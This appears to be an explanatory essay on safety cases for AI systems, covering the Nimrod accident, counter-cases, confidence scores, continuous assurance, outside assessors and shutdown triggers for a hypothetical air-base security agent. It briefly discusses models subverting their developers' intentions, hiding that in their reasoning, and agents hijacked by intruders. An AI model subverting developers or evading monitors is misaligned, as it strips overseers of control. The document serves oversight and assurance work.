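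In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that following all of them would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about the habit of enumerating risks. His criticism resembles the case against checklists, since a list of good practices does not explain why a particular run is safe enough. OpenAI would presumably reply that it has called these early guidelines, and that a list of practices is still better than continuing without one.

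OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and from there to customers. It cites the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the same caution. It is too early to know how often reviewers will stop a model because the argument in its safety case is weak.

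### The Nimrod's safety case

Britain's Ministry of Defence has required safety cases for military equipment for decades, and its experience shows how they can go wrong. Its safety standard for contractors, Defence Standard 00-56, requires an argument that is compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given use in a given environment.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and that the people preparing it had missed the danger. They assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40 percent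 of the hazards open when it handed the case over, and the Ministry of Defence's project team signed it off anyway.

A clean service record could have the same effect on an air base. After the agent has gone 90 days without a mistake, the people writing its case might treat the remaining doubts as formalities. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them short and easy to understand, with the people who operate the equipment closely involved. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind everyone what they were for.

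### Looking for reasons to say no

Even a conscientious writer may look mainly for evidence that supports the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias among the doubts that reviewers should consider, and recommends developing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. At the air base, a second team could argue that the agent will cause the loss of more than 1,000 host-minutes. That team would have much more reason than the original writers to think of the reassuring summary.

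Independent challengers also need access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behavior.
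- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- The model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

These claims could prove false, and Apollo will see training checkpoints, data and monitoring systems while it tests them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz considers the assessors well chosen but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

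### How confident is 95 percent?

People who assess cases disagree about whether to put a number on their confidence. Some numbers are part of a claim, such as the agent's error rate of one in 60 and the 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher, which both come from the same 180 isolations. The official's confidence in the whole case is harder to quantify. If the official were 95 percent confident in each of the four claims, the confidence that all four are true would be between 80 and 95 percent, depending on how much the doubts overlap. But no test produced a figure for the side claim that the agent can do harm only through isolations, and if that claim is wrong, the other figures are irrelevant.

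Another approach is to count defeaters, which are doubts about the case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes a score called a Baconian probability, written x|y, which means that the writers have resolved x of y defeaters. The score is easy to calculate, but nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. If a case at 7|10 has three serious defeaters left, the writers could raise its score to 10|13 by thinking of three trivial ones and answering them, while the serious ones remained unresolved.

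Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They use subjective probabilities to judge whether evidence is strong enough for a claim, but they also require a sound argument and a thorough search for defeaters. This seems right for the agent, because an official would learn more from a list of unresolved doubts than from "95 percent" alone.

### Evidence that expires

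The agent's case could be out of date a week after the official signs it. Several proposals from 2026 try to address this with continuous assurance, which means rechecking the case whenever something relevant changes. Koch would tie each piece of evidence to the exact system version and rules in force when it was collected. Each piece would also come with a list of what could invalidate it, such as a new model or a changed tool. If nobody knows everything a result depends on, more of the system needs retesting.

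Koch also limits what each source of evidence can establish. If the error rate claim requires proof that the isolations were right, a review by analysts can supply it, but a test of the program that enforces the limits cannot, however many times the program passes. A claim is ready for use only when its evidence comes from suitable sources and covers every property the claim requires. One failed result blocks the claim, even if others passed. These rules would stop a unit from filling a gap in its evidence with more of the same kind. Koch's tests check only that the software follows its own rules in prepared scenarios, and Koch does not claim that the software makes real systems safer.

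Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea on real software in *AgentStripes*. They rate one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise continue indefinitely, and separately record how strong the evidence is for each. The result is a level from zero to seven "stripes". An agent can earn two stripes through its code and documentation, but to earn more it must demonstrate its safety behavior in actual runs.

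Language models judged 30 public agents using only code and documentation. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no definite level because the judges had not seen the files they needed. When the judges reviewed the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 did. The levels need independent validation, because all of the researchers work for a company, Algen.AI, and they revised the rules after seeing the first results. But the comparison suggests that a result can depend on which evidence the judges see, so an official should ask who chose the evidence in a package and what they left out.

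### What the official would need

Checking the air base's sum takes a few minutes, but deciding whether its side claim is true requires someone who understands both language models and the base's network. An official with many other systems to review may not have the time, so the official would need independent reviewers, paid from a budget that the program office does not control.

The reviewers would need the test data as well as the summary. With the records of the 180 isolations, they could check whether most were easy cases and how carefully the analysts had reviewed them. The reviewers should also be able to run the agent on alerts they choose. The base's contract with the vendor would have to guarantee this access.

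The official also needs to be able to withdraw the agent's authority quickly. The case could specify when the authority ends:

- Ninety days have passed.
- Someone has changed the model, its instructions, a tool or a tool's description.
- Analysts have found a fourth wrong isolation, when the case allowed for three.
- Staff have confirmed that an intruder controlled the agent.
- A drill has taken longer than two hours.

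After any of these, the agent would go back to recommending isolations for an analyst to approve, until the official accepted a revised case. The agent would still be useful during the review, so the unit would have less reason to delay reporting a problem.

Shutting down a hijacked agent cannot wait until the official has read a report, so the watch officer needs permission to switch it off first and explain later. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the air base could meet the same times at night,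 a hijacking that its monitors detected immediately would amount to at most about 100 host-minutes.
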